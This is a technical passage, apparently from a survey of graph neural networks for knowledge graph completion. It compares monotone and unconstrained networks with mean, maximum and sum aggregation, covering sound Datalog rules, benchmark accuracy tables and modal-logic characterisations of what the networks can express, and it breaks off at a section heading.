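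Morris and colleagues suggest that the standard networks overfitted, learning details of the data that did not carry over to the test set, and that the constraint may have prevented this. A badly chosen threshold would produce the same pattern. They report the area only for the validation set, so their results don't show whether a different threshold would have closed the gap.

The two kinds of network were also trained differently. Only the monotone networks used the 50-fold weight on true facts, which Morris and colleagues had tuned on standard benchmarks. The monotone networks did better on those same benchmarks, so the improvement can't be credited to the constraint alone.

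The losses on WN-hier and WN-sym surprised Morris and colleagues, because every rule that LogInfer used there is monotone. The losses were mainly in precision. With DistMult on WN-hier, precision fell from 89.1% to 79.2% while recall rose from 90.9% to 95.5%. The separate lists may explain this. A monotone network with maximum aggregation can follow R(x, y) → S(x, y) only as part of a broader rule that doesn't require x and y to be linked, so it also predicts S for pairs that shouldn't have it. A standard network can use negative weights to reject some of those pairs.

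Morris and colleagues found a similar pattern with sum aggregation. RESCAL rose from 52.9% to 89.9% on FB15K-237 v1 and from 84.7% to 95.0% on WN18RR v1. The largest drop on the two LogInfer datasets was 13 points, for NAM on WN-hier.

### Pair encoding against scoring functions

The v1 benchmarks allow a rough comparison of the two methods, although the false test facts may differ between the papers. The scoring figures are for monotone RESCAL networks.

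| Benchmark | Pair encoding, accuracy | Scoring with maximum | Scoring with sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| FB15K-237 v1 | 66.1% | 91.0% | 89.9% |
| WN18RR v1 | 81.4% | 95.8% | 95.0% |
| NELL-995 v1 | 88.5% | 70.6% | 83.1% |

Scoring functions clearly outperformed pair encoding on the two benchmarks where pair encoding had missed many facts about unlinked pairs. On FB15K-237 v1, recall rose from 32.7% with pair encoding to 84.9% with a scoring function and maximum aggregation. On NELL-995 v1, pair encoding already had a recall of 80.0% and outperformed every monotone network with a scoring function. Pair encoding can still be the better choice where most missing links are between things that are already linked.

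*Query Entity-Oriented Graph Neural Networks for Knowledge Graph Completion* (2026) presents Q-GNN, an unconstrained network that ranks the candidates for the missing end of a link. It was tested on the same benchmark families but with a different measure, the mean reciprocal rank. This is the average of 1 divided by the correct answer's rank, so a system that always puts the correct answer second gets 0.5. Q-GNN reached 0.714 on WN18RR v1 and 0.460 on FB15K-237 v1, and it beat the other systems on 10 of the 12 benchmarks. The 2022 and 2025 experiments with monotone networks don't report this measure, and accuracy on a balanced set of true and false facts can't be converted into it.

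### Sound rules in the trained networks

The soundness test from the section on extracting rules works for the monotone networks but not for the standard ones. Morris and colleagues applied it to every rule with one condition, and to every rule with two conditions except on FB15K-237 v1, which has too many predicates. The table shows the average number of sound rules with one condition for networks with maximum aggregation.

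| Dataset | Possible rules | Sound with RESCAL | Sound with NAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| FB15K-237 v1 | 162,000 | 4,797 | 155,348 |
| NELL-995 v1 | 980 | 144 | 970 |
| WN18RR v1 | 405 | 52 | 202 |
| WN-hier | 605 | 104 | 141 |
| WN-sym | 605 | 42 | 88 |

A network can have many sound rules and still predict poorly. On NELL-995 v1, almost every possible rule was sound for the NAM networks because they predicted almost everything. Their recall was 100%, but their precision was only 51.7%, barely above what accepting every test fact would give.

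On the LogInfer datasets, the test also shows whether a network learned the rules that generated the added facts. With RESCAL and maximum aggregation, 92% of these rules were sound on WN-sym and 60% on WN-hier. For each of the other 40%, there is some dataset on which the network misses a conclusion of the rule, even though its accuracy on WN-hier was 88.6%.

Morris and colleagues also list a random sample of the sound rules from the RESCAL networks. On WN-hier, one of them is

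has_part(x, y) ∧ member_meronym(z, a) → hypernym(x, a)

A hypernym is a more general term, as "animal" is for "dog", and member_meronym(z, a) means that a is a member of the group z. A car has wheels, and a forest has trees as members, so by this rule "tree" would be a more general term for "car". Separate lists allow rules like this one, whose conditions don't connect the car to the tree.

On FB15K-237 v1, where the RESCAL networks reached 91.0% accuracy, another sound rule in the sample is that if a country has an official language, that language is a county of itself. Accuracy on a fixed list of test facts may not reveal such a rule, because the list may contain no facts about whether a language is a county.

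## Why averaging over neighbours breaks monotonicity

Adding a non-negative number to a collection never lowers its sum or its maximum, but it can lower its mean. A network that averages over neighbours can therefore lose predictions when facts are added, even if none of its weights is negative.

Take the boxed-set network again, with the mean in place of the maximum:

new value = ReLU(own value + mean of the neighbours' values − 1)

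It still predicts BoxSet(x) if the new value of x is at least 1. The table follows The Idiot, and each row includes the facts from the rows above.

| Facts added | Neighbours' values | New value | BoxSet(The Idiot)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes(The Idiot), Series(The Idiot, Demons), Likes(Demons) | 1 | 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 | yes |
| Series(The Idiot, War and Peace) | 1, 0 | 1 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.5 | no |
| Likes(War and Peace) | 1, 1 | 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 | yes |

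The prediction disappears and then returns, although nobody has deleted any facts. *Preservation Theorems for Unravelling-Invariant Classes* uses the same numbers to prove that non-negative weights don't make mean networks monotone. The mean of {1} is 1, but adding a 0 lowers it to 0.5.

The induction used for sum and maximum networks fails for averaging at the step where a node gains neighbours, because a neighbour with a below-average value lowers the mean. Adding a label still can't lower any number, and neither can adding a link that gives a node its first neighbour, since the mean over no neighbours counts as 0.

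Averaging is nevertheless common. Schönherr and Lutz (2025), in *Logical Characterizations of GNNs with Mean Aggregation*, point out that Pinterest's recommender PinSAGE uses it and that software for graph networks often makes it the default. A mean stays within the range of its inputs however many neighbours a node has, and a random sample of neighbours is enough to estimate it. Attention, which a later section covers, is a weighted average.

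### A network that tests for half

Morris and Horrocks study mean networks with non-negative weights, so that any loss of monotonicity must come from the averaging. One of their examples has a single layer that ignores the node's own value. The weight on the neighbours' mean is 1, the bias is 0, the activation function changes nothing, and the threshold is 0.5. If the label is Likes, the output for a book is

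number of liked neighbours / number of neighbours

and the network accepts the book exactly when at least half of its neighbours are liked.

No formula of first-order logic expresses this condition. First-order logic builds statements from "and", "or", "not", "some" and "every". It can express "at least three neighbours are liked" by requiring three different liked neighbours, but it can't express "at least half", which compares two numbers that can both grow without limit. A formula with k uses of "some" or "every" can refer to at most k neighbours at a time, so it can't distinguish a book with k liked and k unliked neighbours, which the network accepts, from a book with k liked and k + 1 unliked ones, which the network rejects.

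First-order logic can express one round of any finite set of if-then rules, even if the rules contain "not". This network therefore has no equivalent program, and the method that turns maximum and sum networks into Datalog can't work for mean networks in general.

Schönherr and Lutz identify a logic that fits better. Its basic statements have the form "at least a fraction r of the neighbours satisfy this condition", and these can be nested. On graphs with at most n nodes, for any fixed n, this logic expresses exactly what mean networks can compute. A mean network uses only proportions, so it can't count neighbours as a sum network does. Schönherr and Lutz show that replacing every node in a graph with three copies, and linking the copies accordingly, changes no node's output.

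### How other neighbours dilute a rule

A mean network can still have sound Datalog rules, but few useful ones. Consider the rule that described the boxed-set network with maximum aggregation:

Likes(x) ∧ Series(x, y) ∧ Likes(y) → BoxSet(x)

Suppose a liked book has one liked neighbour and m unliked ones. The rule still derives BoxSet, but the mean network computes

ReLU(1 + 1/(m + 1) − 1) = 1/(m + 1)

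A single unliked neighbour removes the prediction when the threshold is 1, and ten remove it when the threshold is 0.1. For any threshold above 0, some number of unliked neighbours makes the rule unsound.

Morris and Horrocks turn this dilution into a general theorem. It covers rules about a node's labels and neighbours that may use "and", "or" and "at least n neighbours such that", with conditions on neighbours of neighbours and so on. If such a rule is sound for a mean network with non-negative weights, it follows from a finite set of sound rules with only two kinds of condition:

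- The node has a certain label.
- The node has at least one link of a certain type, whatever is at the other end.

The proof removes the conditions on neighbours one at a time. Suppose this version of the Dostoevsky rule is sound for a mean network:

WrittenBy(x, z) ∧ Author(z, y) ∧ Likes(y) → Recommend(x)

Give a book one author who has written something the reader likes, and add m authors about whom nothing else is known. As m grows, the network's output for the book approaches its output for a book with one unknown author. If that limit were below the threshold, the output would fall below the threshold for some finite m, and the rule would be unsound. The network must therefore recommend a book with one unknown author, which makes this rule sound too:

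WrittenBy(x, z) → Recommend(x)

A mean network can therefore follow the sensible rule on every dataset only if it recommends every book that has an author. A sound rule has to hold on every dataset, even an unrealistic one in which a book has thousands of unknown authors.

The argument requires continuous activation functions, because a function with a jump could keep the output above the threshold for every m. It also requires the network to accept scores equal to the threshold. If the boxed-set network accepted every score strictly above 0, one liked neighbour would always be enough, because 1/(m + 1) never reaches 0. That network would make the same predictions as the maximum version and would be monotone. Morris and Horrocks acknowledge that a strict threshold leads to different results, but study the non-strict one because earlier work on monotone networks used it.

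They left open whether their theorem covers every monotone rule in ALCQ, a standard logic for describing classes of things, which also allows "not" and "every neighbour". *Preservation Theorems for Unravelling-Invariant Classes* shows that the rules in the theorem are exactly those in ALCQ that survive injective homomorphisms. ALCQ rules don't mention constants, so for them surviving injective homomorphisms is the same as surviving added facts.

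### Testing a rule on one small graph

The theorem leaves a finite list of candidate rules. With u labels and c types of link, there are u · 2^(u + c) candidates, and checking each one takes one run of the network. The test dataset contains a node a with the rule's labels and a blank node b, and a has one link to b of each type the rule requires. The rule is sound exactly when the network predicts its conclusion for a.

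One run is enough, even though the network isn't monotone, because no other neighbours would give a lower mean than b does. Node b has no labels and no outgoing links, so its numbers in every layer are as low as any node's can be.

The test dataset for the rule Likes(x) ∧ Series(x, y) → BoxSet(x) is {Likes(a), Series(a, b)}. On this dataset, the boxed-set network with the mean computes ReLU(1 + 0 − 1) = 0, so it does not predict BoxSet(a) and the rule is unsound. The other three candidate rules have fewer conditions and are also unsound. The network therefore makes predictions but has no sound rule of the kind the theorem covers, whereas a single rule completely describes the same network with the maximum in place of the mean.

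### Explaining one prediction

To explain predictions that no such rule covers, Morris and Horrocks limit the number of neighbours. Their method records the labels of the node, of its neighbours, and so on for as many steps as the network has layers. For every type of link it finds at a node, it adds the condition that there are no further links of that type. For The Idiot with its one liked neighbour, this gives

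Likes(x) ∧ Series(x, y) ∧ Likes(y) ∧ (x has at most one Series neighbour) → BoxSet(x)

Wherever this rule applies, the node has as many neighbours as The Idiot had, and each has a value at least as high. The mean can't be lower, so the rule is sound. But it isn't monotone, because it stops applying when War and Peace joins the series. The network no longer makes its prediction either.

These rules can be very long, but a user can shorten them by deleting facts as long as the network still makes the prediction. Labels can be deleted one at a time, but a node's links of one type must all be deleted together. Deleting only some of them would lower the maximum number of neighbours the rule allows, and the rule would no longer apply to the original node. A user can also raise this maximum by some number if the network still makes the prediction after the node gains that many blank neighbours.

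Morris and Horrocks generated such explanations for LUBM, a synthetic dataset about universities in which the task is to predict labels such as Course and GraduateStudent. The explanations were rules with 25 conditions on average. When they first tried a simple rule built from the node's own labels and link types, the average fell to 11. Of 1,990 correct predictions, only 22 on average still needed the longer kind of rule. One explanation for a prediction of the label Department had 1,914 conditions.

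### Accuracy with and without non-negative weights

Morris and Horrocks trained two-layer networks five times on each dataset, with and without clamping negative weights to 0. They used pair encoding for link prediction. The table gives average accuracy in percent. "WN with exceptions" is a WordNet dataset in which some facts follow only if another fact is absent.

| Dataset | Mean, unconstrained | Mean, non-negative | Maximum, non-negative | Sum, non-negative |
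|---|---|---|---|---|
| LUBM | 97.1 | 91.5 | 91.6 | 91.0 |
| WN-hier | 99.5 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 98.8 |
| WN-sym | 99.4 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| WN with exceptions | 86.2 | 71.6 | 69.5 | 66.9 |
| FB15K-237 v1 | 68.7 | 71.8 | 75.8 | 73.8 |
| WN18RR v1 | 93.7 | 95.5 | 95.5 | 94.9 |
| NELL-995 v1 | 75.2 | 93.4 | 93.2 | 92.0 |

Non-negative weights raised the mean networks' accuracy on all three standard benchmarks. On two of them, the gains came from recall, which rose from 53.4% to 99.4% on NELL-995 v1 and from 39.3% to 64.8% on FB15K-237 v1. Precision fell on both, and on FB15K-237 v1 it dropped from 95.4% to 75.4%.

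With non-negative weights, the mean was about as accurate as the maximum and the sum, so giving up monotonicity did little to improve accuracy. It hardly helped even on the dataset with exceptions, where one might expect a non-monotone network to have an advantage. A mean falls when any below-average neighbour is added, so it is a poor substitute for a condition such as "unless this particular fact is present".

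### Sound rules recovered

The researchers then searched the non-negative mean networks for sound rules. They checked all 360,448 candidates on each WordNet dataset and only short rules on the other datasets. The counts are averages over the five networks and leave out any rule that follows from a shorter one.

| Dataset | Most conditions searched | Sound rules with conditions | Sound rules without conditions |
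|---|---|---|---|
| LUBM | 4 | 11.6 | 2 |
| WN-hier | all | 22.6 | 0 |
| WN-sym | all | 0.4 | 0 |
| WN with exceptions | all | 53.6 | 0 |
| FB15K-237 v1 | 1 | 136 | 29 |
| WN18RR v1 | all | 0 | 0 |
| NELL-995 v1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The result for WN-sym is odd, because the networks reached 100% accuracy on data generated by rules of the form R(x, y) → R(y, x). Earlier work had found all of these rules to be sound in sum networks with non-negative weights. Morris and Horrocks attribute the difference to dilution. They conclude that in link prediction, every sound monotone rule for a mean network follows from rules about a single ordered pair, such as R(x, y) → S(x, y).

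This conclusion seems too strong for pair encoding. The node for (y, x) has only one reversed pair as a neighbour, the node for (x, y), so added facts cannot dilute that neighbour's label. A mean network that copies the label, as in the WrittenBy example, follows the symmetry rule on every dataset. The search would miss this rule because its candidates ignore neighbours' labels, so the low count on WN-sym may be due to the search rather than the networks.

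### Sound rules that make no sense

A sound rule without conditions applies to everything. In LUBM, one such rule is that everything is a publication. Morris and Horrocks attribute this rule to publications in LUBM having no incoming links, the only kind their networks use. If a publication's label is missing, the network may have only its biases to work with, so it can recognise the publication only if the biases alone reach the threshold. With non-negative weights, no other node can score below that level, so the network classifies every node as a publication.

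Other sound rules in the LUBM networks include:

- Every department is an undergraduate student.
- Everyone who advises someone is a full professor.
- Every graduate student is a research assistant.

Some rules are sensible, such as the rule that anything with a teacher and students is a course. Others are not. On FB15K-237 v1, an average of 29 rules had no conditions, and under one of these, any two things are siblings. Under another rule for that dataset, if a place lies in a state, that state is the place's film genre.

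The LUBM networks nevertheless averaged 91.5% accuracy and 96.4% recall. Because of the publication rule, the network will label any department, student or course that someone adds later as a publication. When it labels a real paper as a publication, that counts as a success in the test, even though the network would have given the same label to anything.

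## Unconstrained networks and the price of constraining them

Non-negative weights guarantee that sum and maximum networks keep their predictions when facts are added. *Relational Graph Convolutional Networks Do Not Learn Sound Rules* measures experimentally what a network gains or loses without this constraint. The network is a relational graph convolutional network (R-GCN), a 2018 model that researchers still use as a baseline. Here it follows the layer formula from the section on non-negative weights, with sum aggregation and weights of either sign.

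On every dataset, no Datalog rule was sound for the trained R-GCN, even when it classified 99.66% of the test facts correctly. The proof uses the network's weights, because the claim covers every possible rule and running the network on examples could never establish it.

### Reading monotonicity off the weights

A channel is one position in a node's list of numbers. In the last layer, each channel stands for one predicate. A network with negative weights can still be monotone in some of its output channels. For example, added facts may remove a BoxSet prediction but never a Recommend prediction.

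The simplest test marks each channel as safe or unsafe, one layer at a time. All input channels are safe, because added facts only turn 0s into 1s. A channel in a later layer is safe if it has no negative weights and gives weight 0 to every unsafe channel in the previous layer. In the paper's example, a layer computes three new channels from four old ones, and the third old channel is unsafe. The neighbours' weights are all 0, so only the node's own numbers count.

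| | Old 1 (safe) | Old 2 (safe) | Old 3 (unsafe) | Old 4 (safe) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 | unsafe |
| New 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | safe |
| New 3 | −8 | −1 | 0 | −2 | unsafe |

Only new channel 2 is safe. New channel 1 has no negative weights, but it depends on old channel 3, which may fall, and new channel 3 has negative weights. The earlier proof by induction still works for the safe channels because they never depend on the unsafe ones. The soundness test for rules therefore works too, as long as the rule's conclusion belongs to a safe output channel.

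An unsafe channel may still be monotone, because two negative weights can cancel out. If a first-layer channel computes ReLU(1 − Read) and the next layer gives it the weight −1, its contribution rises from −1 to 0 when someone adds a Read fact. The simple test still rejects the result.

A finer classification sorts channels by the direction in which added facts can move them. A stable channel never changes, an increasing one never falls, and a decreasing one never rises. A channel is undetermined if the signs of the weights aren't enough to place it in one of these classes. The input channels are increasing. The next table shows how a new channel gets its class from three old ones, again without any influence from neighbours.

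| Weight on an increasing channel | Weight on a decreasing channel | Weight on an undetermined channel | New channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | stable |
| 2 | −1 | 0 | increasing |
| −3 | 0 | 0 | decreasing |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | undetermined |
| 5 | 0 | −1 | undetermined |

In the fourth row, one term can rise while the other falls, and the total may go either way.

Neighbours complicate this because an added link brings a new term into the sum. If a decreasing channel falls at the old neighbours while a new neighbour contributes a positive number, the sum can rise or fall. Any non-zero weight on a neighbour's decreasing channel therefore makes the result undetermined. A stable channel can also change the sum, since each new neighbour adds its fixed value.

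### Proving that no rule is sound

Decreasing and undetermined channels can still have sound rules. Suppose a book's score for Recommend is 1 − 0.1 · Read and the threshold is 0.5. The score never drops below 0.9, so the network recommends every book, and every rule that concludes Recommend is sound. Proving that a channel has no sound rules requires showing that added facts can lower its score without limit. The paper calls such a channel unbounded.

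Take a network with one layer that scores a book x by adding up, over its neighbours in a series,

2 · Likes − 0.01 · Read

and predicts BoxSet(x) if the total is at least 1. Consider the rule

Series(x, y) ∧ Likes(y) → BoxSet(x)

On the dataset {Series(a, b), Likes(b)}, the score of a is 2, so the network predicts BoxSet(a). If a is also linked to d other books that the reader has read but not marked as liked, the score becomes 2 − 0.01d. The network still makes the prediction with 100 such books, when the score is exactly 1, but not with 101, when it is 0.99. The rule still derives BoxSet(a) because its conditions are still in the data, so the rule is unsound.

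The same attack works against every other rule that concludes BoxSet. A rule has finitely many conditions, so a has a finite score in the dataset made from them, and adding enough read neighbours will cancel that score. Adding conditions or inequalities to the rule only raises the number of neighbours needed.

In a network with two layers, the negative signal has to get through the ReLU in between. Suppose the first layer computes two channels from each neighbour's labels, and the second layer combines them:

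| | Weight on first input | Weight on second input |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden 1, from the neighbours' Likes and Read | 1 | −1 |
| Hidden 2, from the neighbours' Likes and Read | −2 | 1 |
| BoxSet, from the neighbours' hidden 1 and hidden 2 | 1 | −0.5 |

A neighbour with only the label Likes sends (1, −2) to the hidden channels. ReLU turns this into (1, 0), which contributes +1 to BoxSet. A neighbour with only the label Read sends (−1, 1), which becomes (0, 1) and contributes −0.5, so an attacker needs a neighbour of this kind.

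Suppose the book gains d new unlabelled neighbours, each of which has d neighbours labelled Read. With biases of 0, each new neighbour has the hidden values (0, d), and together they contribute −0.5d², which is −50 for d = 10 and −5,000 for d = 100. Biases would change the hidden values by a fixed amount per neighbour, so their total effect grows only in proportion to d, and the d² term outweighs it when d is large. A final ReLU or sigmoid turns a very negative number into 0 or almost 0, which is below any positive threshold once d is large enough.

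Finding one suitable pattern of labels and links proves that a channel is unbounded, but failing to find one among the patterns tried does not prove that the channel is bounded.

Every output channel of every standard R-GCN in the experiments was unbounded. Training normally starts from random weights of both signs, and nothing in the process pushes an unhelpful weight to exactly 0. Even a leftover weight of −0.01, which may make no difference on the training facts, is enough for the proof.

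### Data made from simple rules

Nobody knows which rules a good network should follow on ordinary benchmarks. The researchers built rules they chose into LogInfer, so they could check whether a network had learned those rules or only matched the test facts.

MGCN is the standard R-GCN with every negative weight clamped to 0. On one dataset made from simple monotone rules, the two networks were equally accurate, but only MGCN had learned anything that holds on every dataset.

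| | R-GCN | MGCN |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 99.66% | 99.67% |
| Planted rules that are sound | 0% | 98% |

The constraint did not hurt performance here, because negative weights were not useful for the task. Without them, the network could do little except follow the rules.

Pair encoding gives each linked pair its own node, so a rule such as R(x, y) → S(x, y) has its condition and conclusion at the same node, and one positive weight is enough to express it. That may be why MGCN avoided the loss of accuracy that Morris and colleagues found on such data with scoring functions, which work from a separate list for each node.

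### Rules with exceptions

The researchers also extended LogInfer with rules that contain "not", of the form

R(x, y) ∧ not S(y, z) → T(x, y)

where the second condition means that y has no S link to anything. One dataset mixes such rules with ordinary ones of the form R(x, y) → S(x, y).

A monotone network can't follow the negated rule, because if it predicts T(a, b) from {R(a, b)}, it must still predict it after S(b, c) is added. It can either ignore the exception and make false predictions, or not predict T and miss true facts. If the facts around two pairs match except for the S link, the network gets at most one of the two test facts right.

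For an unconstrained network the rule is easy. With pair encoding, the first layer can count the S links that start from y, and the second can compute

T(x, y) = ReLU(R(x, y) − number of S links from y)

If R(x, y) is in the data, the result is 1 when y has no S link and 0 otherwise. The channel is unbounded, and here it should be, because no rule without "not" describes T correctly.

The constraint reduced accuracy on this dataset from 89.0% with R-GCN to 66.9% with MGCN. Morris and Horrocks note that the dataset explicitly penalises monotone behaviour, so the 22-point gap is closer to a worst case than to a typical loss.

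Two later papers by overlapping groups of researchers repeated the comparison with other networks. Morris and Horrocks used mean aggregation on the same dataset. Morris and colleagues used maximum aggregation and scoring functions on a second dataset, which mixes negated rules with rules of the form

R(x, y) ∧ S(y, z) ∧ T(w, x) → P(x, y)

Each cell gives the percentage for the standard network and then for the one with non-negative weights.

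| Network | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, pair encoding | 86.2 → 71.6 | 84.7 → 80.1 | 88.4 → 58.8 |
| Maximum, RESCAL | 78.0 → 73.2 | 77.4 → 75.9 | 79.1 → 68.0 |
| Maximum, TuckER | 77.5 → 71.5 | 77.6 → 80.2 | 77.2 → 57.3 |
| Maximum, DistMult | 75.0 → 69.7 | 78.4 → 71.2 | 68.9 → 66.5 |
| Maximum, NAM | 76.7 → 59.7 | 74.6 → 59.0 | 81.3 → 63.1 |

Accuracy fell in all five comparisons. The mean, RESCAL and TuckER networks mostly erred by predicting too few facts, so their recall fell far more than their precision. DistMult lost mainly precision, and NAM lost a lot of both. Accuracy dropped much less for the first three scoring functions (about five points) than for R-GCN, but their standard versions were also well below 89%, so their accuracy had less room to fall. About 40% of the planted rules were sound for the monotone networks with scoring functions.

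### Constraining only some of the channels

Between the two extremes, a developer can remove the negative weights that hardly matter and keep the ones that do. The method is another kind of clamping. Training proceeds as usual but repeatedly sets every weight whose absolute value is below a threshold to 0.

A threshold of 0.05 would set the weight of −0.01 in the first example to 0. The score would become 2 · Likes summed over the neighbours, the BoxSet channel would be safe, and the rule about a liked neighbour would be sound. A weight of −1 that represents a real exception would stay unchanged. Clamping small positive weights also helps, because a channel can be safe only if its weight on every unsafe channel is exactly 0.

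The researchers tried three settings, named R-0, R-25 and R-50, from the mildest to the strictest. Stricter clamping produced more monotone channels and more sound rules, but lower accuracy. The results on the dataset with exceptions follow.

| Training | Accuracy | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| R-GCN, no clamping | 89.0% | |
| R-0 | 79.5% | −9.5 |
| R-25 | 71.1% | −8.4 |
| R-50 | 69.6% | −1.5 |
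| MGCN, no negative weights | 66.9% | −2.7 |

Even at its mildest setting, the compromise lost almost ten points, and R-25 already lost about four fifths as much as MGCN. A weight's size is evidently a poor guide to its importance on this dataset. Several small weights can together represent an exception, and clamping removes them all.

A partly monotone network also gives a weaker guarantee when a user feeds its predictions back in. Suppose Recommend is a monotone channel and BoxSet is not. The network predicts a BoxSet fact in the first round and recommends a book in the second round because of it. If added facts remove the BoxSet prediction, the recommendation may disappear too, because monotone channels keep their predictions only if their input facts remain.

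### Whether the counterexamples matter in practice

The proof for unbounded channels uses graphs that may never occur. With a weight of −0.01, an attack on the example rule needs 101 read neighbours, which a publisher's long series might have. With a weight of −0.000001, it needs more than a million. Both networks get the verdict "no sound rule", although a bookshop could safely rely on the rule in the second.

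It is more useful for such a shop to ask how many extra neighbours a node can have before a rule fails. In the example with −0.01, the rule becomes sound if we add the condition that x has at most 100 neighbours, because one liked neighbour contributes at least 1.99 and 99 others can subtract at most 0.99. Datalog does not allow such a condition, since an added fact can make it false. So an R-GCN without sound Datalog rules may still have sound rules of other kinds.

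However, large knowledge graphs contain nodes with enormous numbers of links, such as a country linked to everyone born there. Test sets drawn from small benchmark graphs provide little evidence about such nodes, and someone who wants to remove a prediction can add links on purpose. The 99.66% accuracy shows that the network handles graphs like its test graph, and the proof shows that this reliability has a limit, but neither shows where the limit is.

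Pair encoding weakens the result in a different way, because the proof is about coloured graphs in general and pair encoding produces only some of them. The node for a pair (x, y) is linked only to x, to y and to the reversed pair, however many facts are added. Added facts can still affect it through the nodes for x and y, which can gain neighbours without limit, as in the network that counts S links. But a counterexample that attaches other new neighbours to the pair node itself doesn't correspond to any dataset. Soundness on all coloured graphs therefore carries over to link prediction, but a rule that fails on some coloured graph might still hold for every dataset.

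The proof also depends on unnormalised sums. In the original R-GCN, the sum can be divided by the number of neighbours, and Morris and Horrocks treat this version as standard. With this mean, the example score would approach −0.01 as read neighbours were added, instead of falling without limit. This limit is still below the threshold of 1, but in another network the book's own labels might keep the score above it. The result for sums therefore doesn't settle whether the same holds for the original R-GCN.

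Benchmark scores are also an unreliable measure of what a network loses by being constrained, because they depend on the encoding and the threshold as well as the weights. *Bridging Max Graph Neural Networks and Datalog with Negation* (Tena Cucala and Cuenca Grau, 2024) tested unconstrained maximum networks on the 12 benchmarks from the 2022 experiments. AnyBURL and DRUM have the same accuracy in both papers, which suggests that the results can be compared with those of the 2022 monotone networks. The unconstrained networks were more accurate on all eight versions of FB15K-237 and WN18RR, and less accurate on all four versions of NELL-995. Average accuracy over the 12 benchmarks was almost the same, at 74.5% without the constraint and 74.6% with it.

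However, the weights can't be the only difference. On WN18RR v1, the monotone network of 2022 had a recall of 62.8% because it missed the facts about unlinked pairs, which no network with pair encoding can predict. The unconstrained network reached 86.7% on the same benchmark, so the encoding or the choice of test facts must have changed between the two papers.

The choice of threshold alone can reverse a ranking. On NELL-995 v3, the unconstrained maximum network had the lowest accuracy of the four systems that Tena Cucala and Cuenca Grau compared (59.0%), but the largest area under the precision-recall curve (78.7%), which takes all thresholds into account. Accuracy reported alone may therefore measure how well the threshold suited the test data.

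### Rules with "not" for maximum networks

Tena Cucala and Cuenca Grau also prove that every unconstrained maximum network has an equivalent program if the rules may contain "not". With maximum aggregation, each number in the network has only finitely many possible values. The inputs are 0 or 1, so their maximum is too, and each later layer combines finitely many values in finitely many ways. Sum aggregation lacks this property because each added neighbour can produce a new total.

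The program introduces an extra predicate for each possible value, such as "channel 3 of x is 0.7 after layer 1". A rule for a maximum of 0.7 requires that some neighbour has the value 0.7 and, using negation, that no neighbour has a larger one. For a network with L layers, the program runs for L + 2 rounds: one to encode the data, one for each layer, and one to turn the final numbers into facts. If the weights are non-negative and the activation and classification functions are increasing, the negated conditions can be removed, which leaves an ordinary Datalog program.

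The number of possible values is finite but can be huge. With 10 predicates and four link colours, a first-layer number depends on 10 zeros and ones from the node itself and 40 from its neighbours, which allows up to 2⁵⁰ combinations, or about 10¹⁵. Tena Cucala and Cuenca Grau tried to extract the full programs for their trained networks and found it impractical.

They could explain single predictions by extracting only the rules that each one used. This took between 8 and 37 seconds, and the explanations ranged from 48 rules on WN18RR v4 to 1,127 on FB15K-237 v1. They acknowledge that so many rules are hard to interpret. A monotone maximum network needs only one rule to explain a prediction, because the rule doesn't have to list all the facts that would have prevented the prediction.

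## What monotone graph networks cannot express

A monotone network can fail to express a pattern for two reasons. If an added fact can make the pattern stop holding, no monotone model can express it. Other patterns, such as transitivity and reachability, keep all their cases when facts are added, but the network's architecture still can't detect them.

### Patterns with exceptions

To show that no monotone model can follow a pattern, we only need one dataset where the pattern holds and one added fact that breaks it. The table gives such a dataset and fact for each of three everyday patterns, using the closed-world reading, where a missing fact counts as false.

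| Pattern | Data | Added fact that breaks it | What a monotone model must accept to catch every case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana is unmarried | Person(Ana) | MarriedTo(Ana, Ben) | every person |
| Acme is Ana's current employer | WorksFor(Ana, Acme) | Left(Ana, Acme) | every employer Ana has had |
| Ana has exactly two children | ParentOf(Ana, Cleo), ParentOf(Ana, Dov) | ParentOf(Ana, Eva) | everyone with two or more children |

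As with the planted exceptions in the previous section, a monotone model has to make false predictions or miss true facts. The last column shows the false predictions it must make if it misses no true facts. If it never makes a false prediction, it can't predict any of the three patterns, since someone could always add a fact about a marriage, a resignation or another child.

Whether this is a fault depends on how complete the data are. Under the open-world assumption, a missing MarriedTo fact doesn't show that Ana is unmarried, so drawing no conclusion from it is correct.

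A developer can sometimes handle the non-monotone part with a rule outside the network. For example, "at least two children" and "at least three children" are both monotone, so a network can predict both labels, and the rule can select people who have the first but not the second. The combined system is not monotone, but only that one readable rule can withdraw a prediction.

### A logic for what a node can see

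Which monotone patterns can a graph network follow? Wałęga and Cuenca Grau answer this for networks that label nodes, using modal logic. A modal formula is true or false at a particular node, and it describes that node and what lies around it:

- A label such as Likes is true at every node that has it.
- ∧, ∨ and ¬ mean "and", "or" and "not".
- ◇φ is true at a node if at least one of its neighbours satisfies φ.
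- ◇≥k φ is true if at least k of its neighbours satisfy φ.

The symbols can be nested, so ◇◇Likes means that a liked book can be reached in two steps. The depth of a formula is the largest number of diamonds nested inside one another.

The boxed-set network with maximum aggregation accepts a book exactly when this formula is true:

Likes ∧ ◇Likes

With the sum, two liked neighbours are also enough:

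(Likes ∧ ◇Likes) ∨ ◇≥2 Likes

Added facts can't make either formula false. They can make a negated formula false, and the position of the negation affects which facts do so. ¬Read becomes false only if the node itself gains the label Read, while ¬◇Likes, "no neighbour is liked", becomes false as soon as the node has a liked neighbour.

### Three guarantees and three logics

Wałęga and Cuenca Grau pair each of three guarantees with a logic and a type of network. In the table, a layer is monotone if its aggregation and combination functions never decrease when their inputs increase.

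| Predictions survive | Logic | Restriction on formulas | Matching network | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | existential graded modal logic | ¬ only directly before a label | monotone layers after a layer that preprocesses labels | ¬Read ∧ ◇≥2 Likes |
| Injective homomorphisms | existential-positive graded modal logic | no ¬ | monotone layers | ◇≥2 Likes |
| All homomorphisms | existential-positive modal logic | no ¬, and no counting beyond "at least one" | monotone layers with maximum aggregation | ◇Likes |

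The predictions of a graph network with L layers have one of these guarantees exactly when a formula of depth at most L in the corresponding logic describes them. This holds for any weights and aggregation, including negative weights that happen to cancel out.

The stronger the guarantee, the less a network can express: each row of the table allows fewer formulas than the row above it.

### Why finitely many patterns are enough

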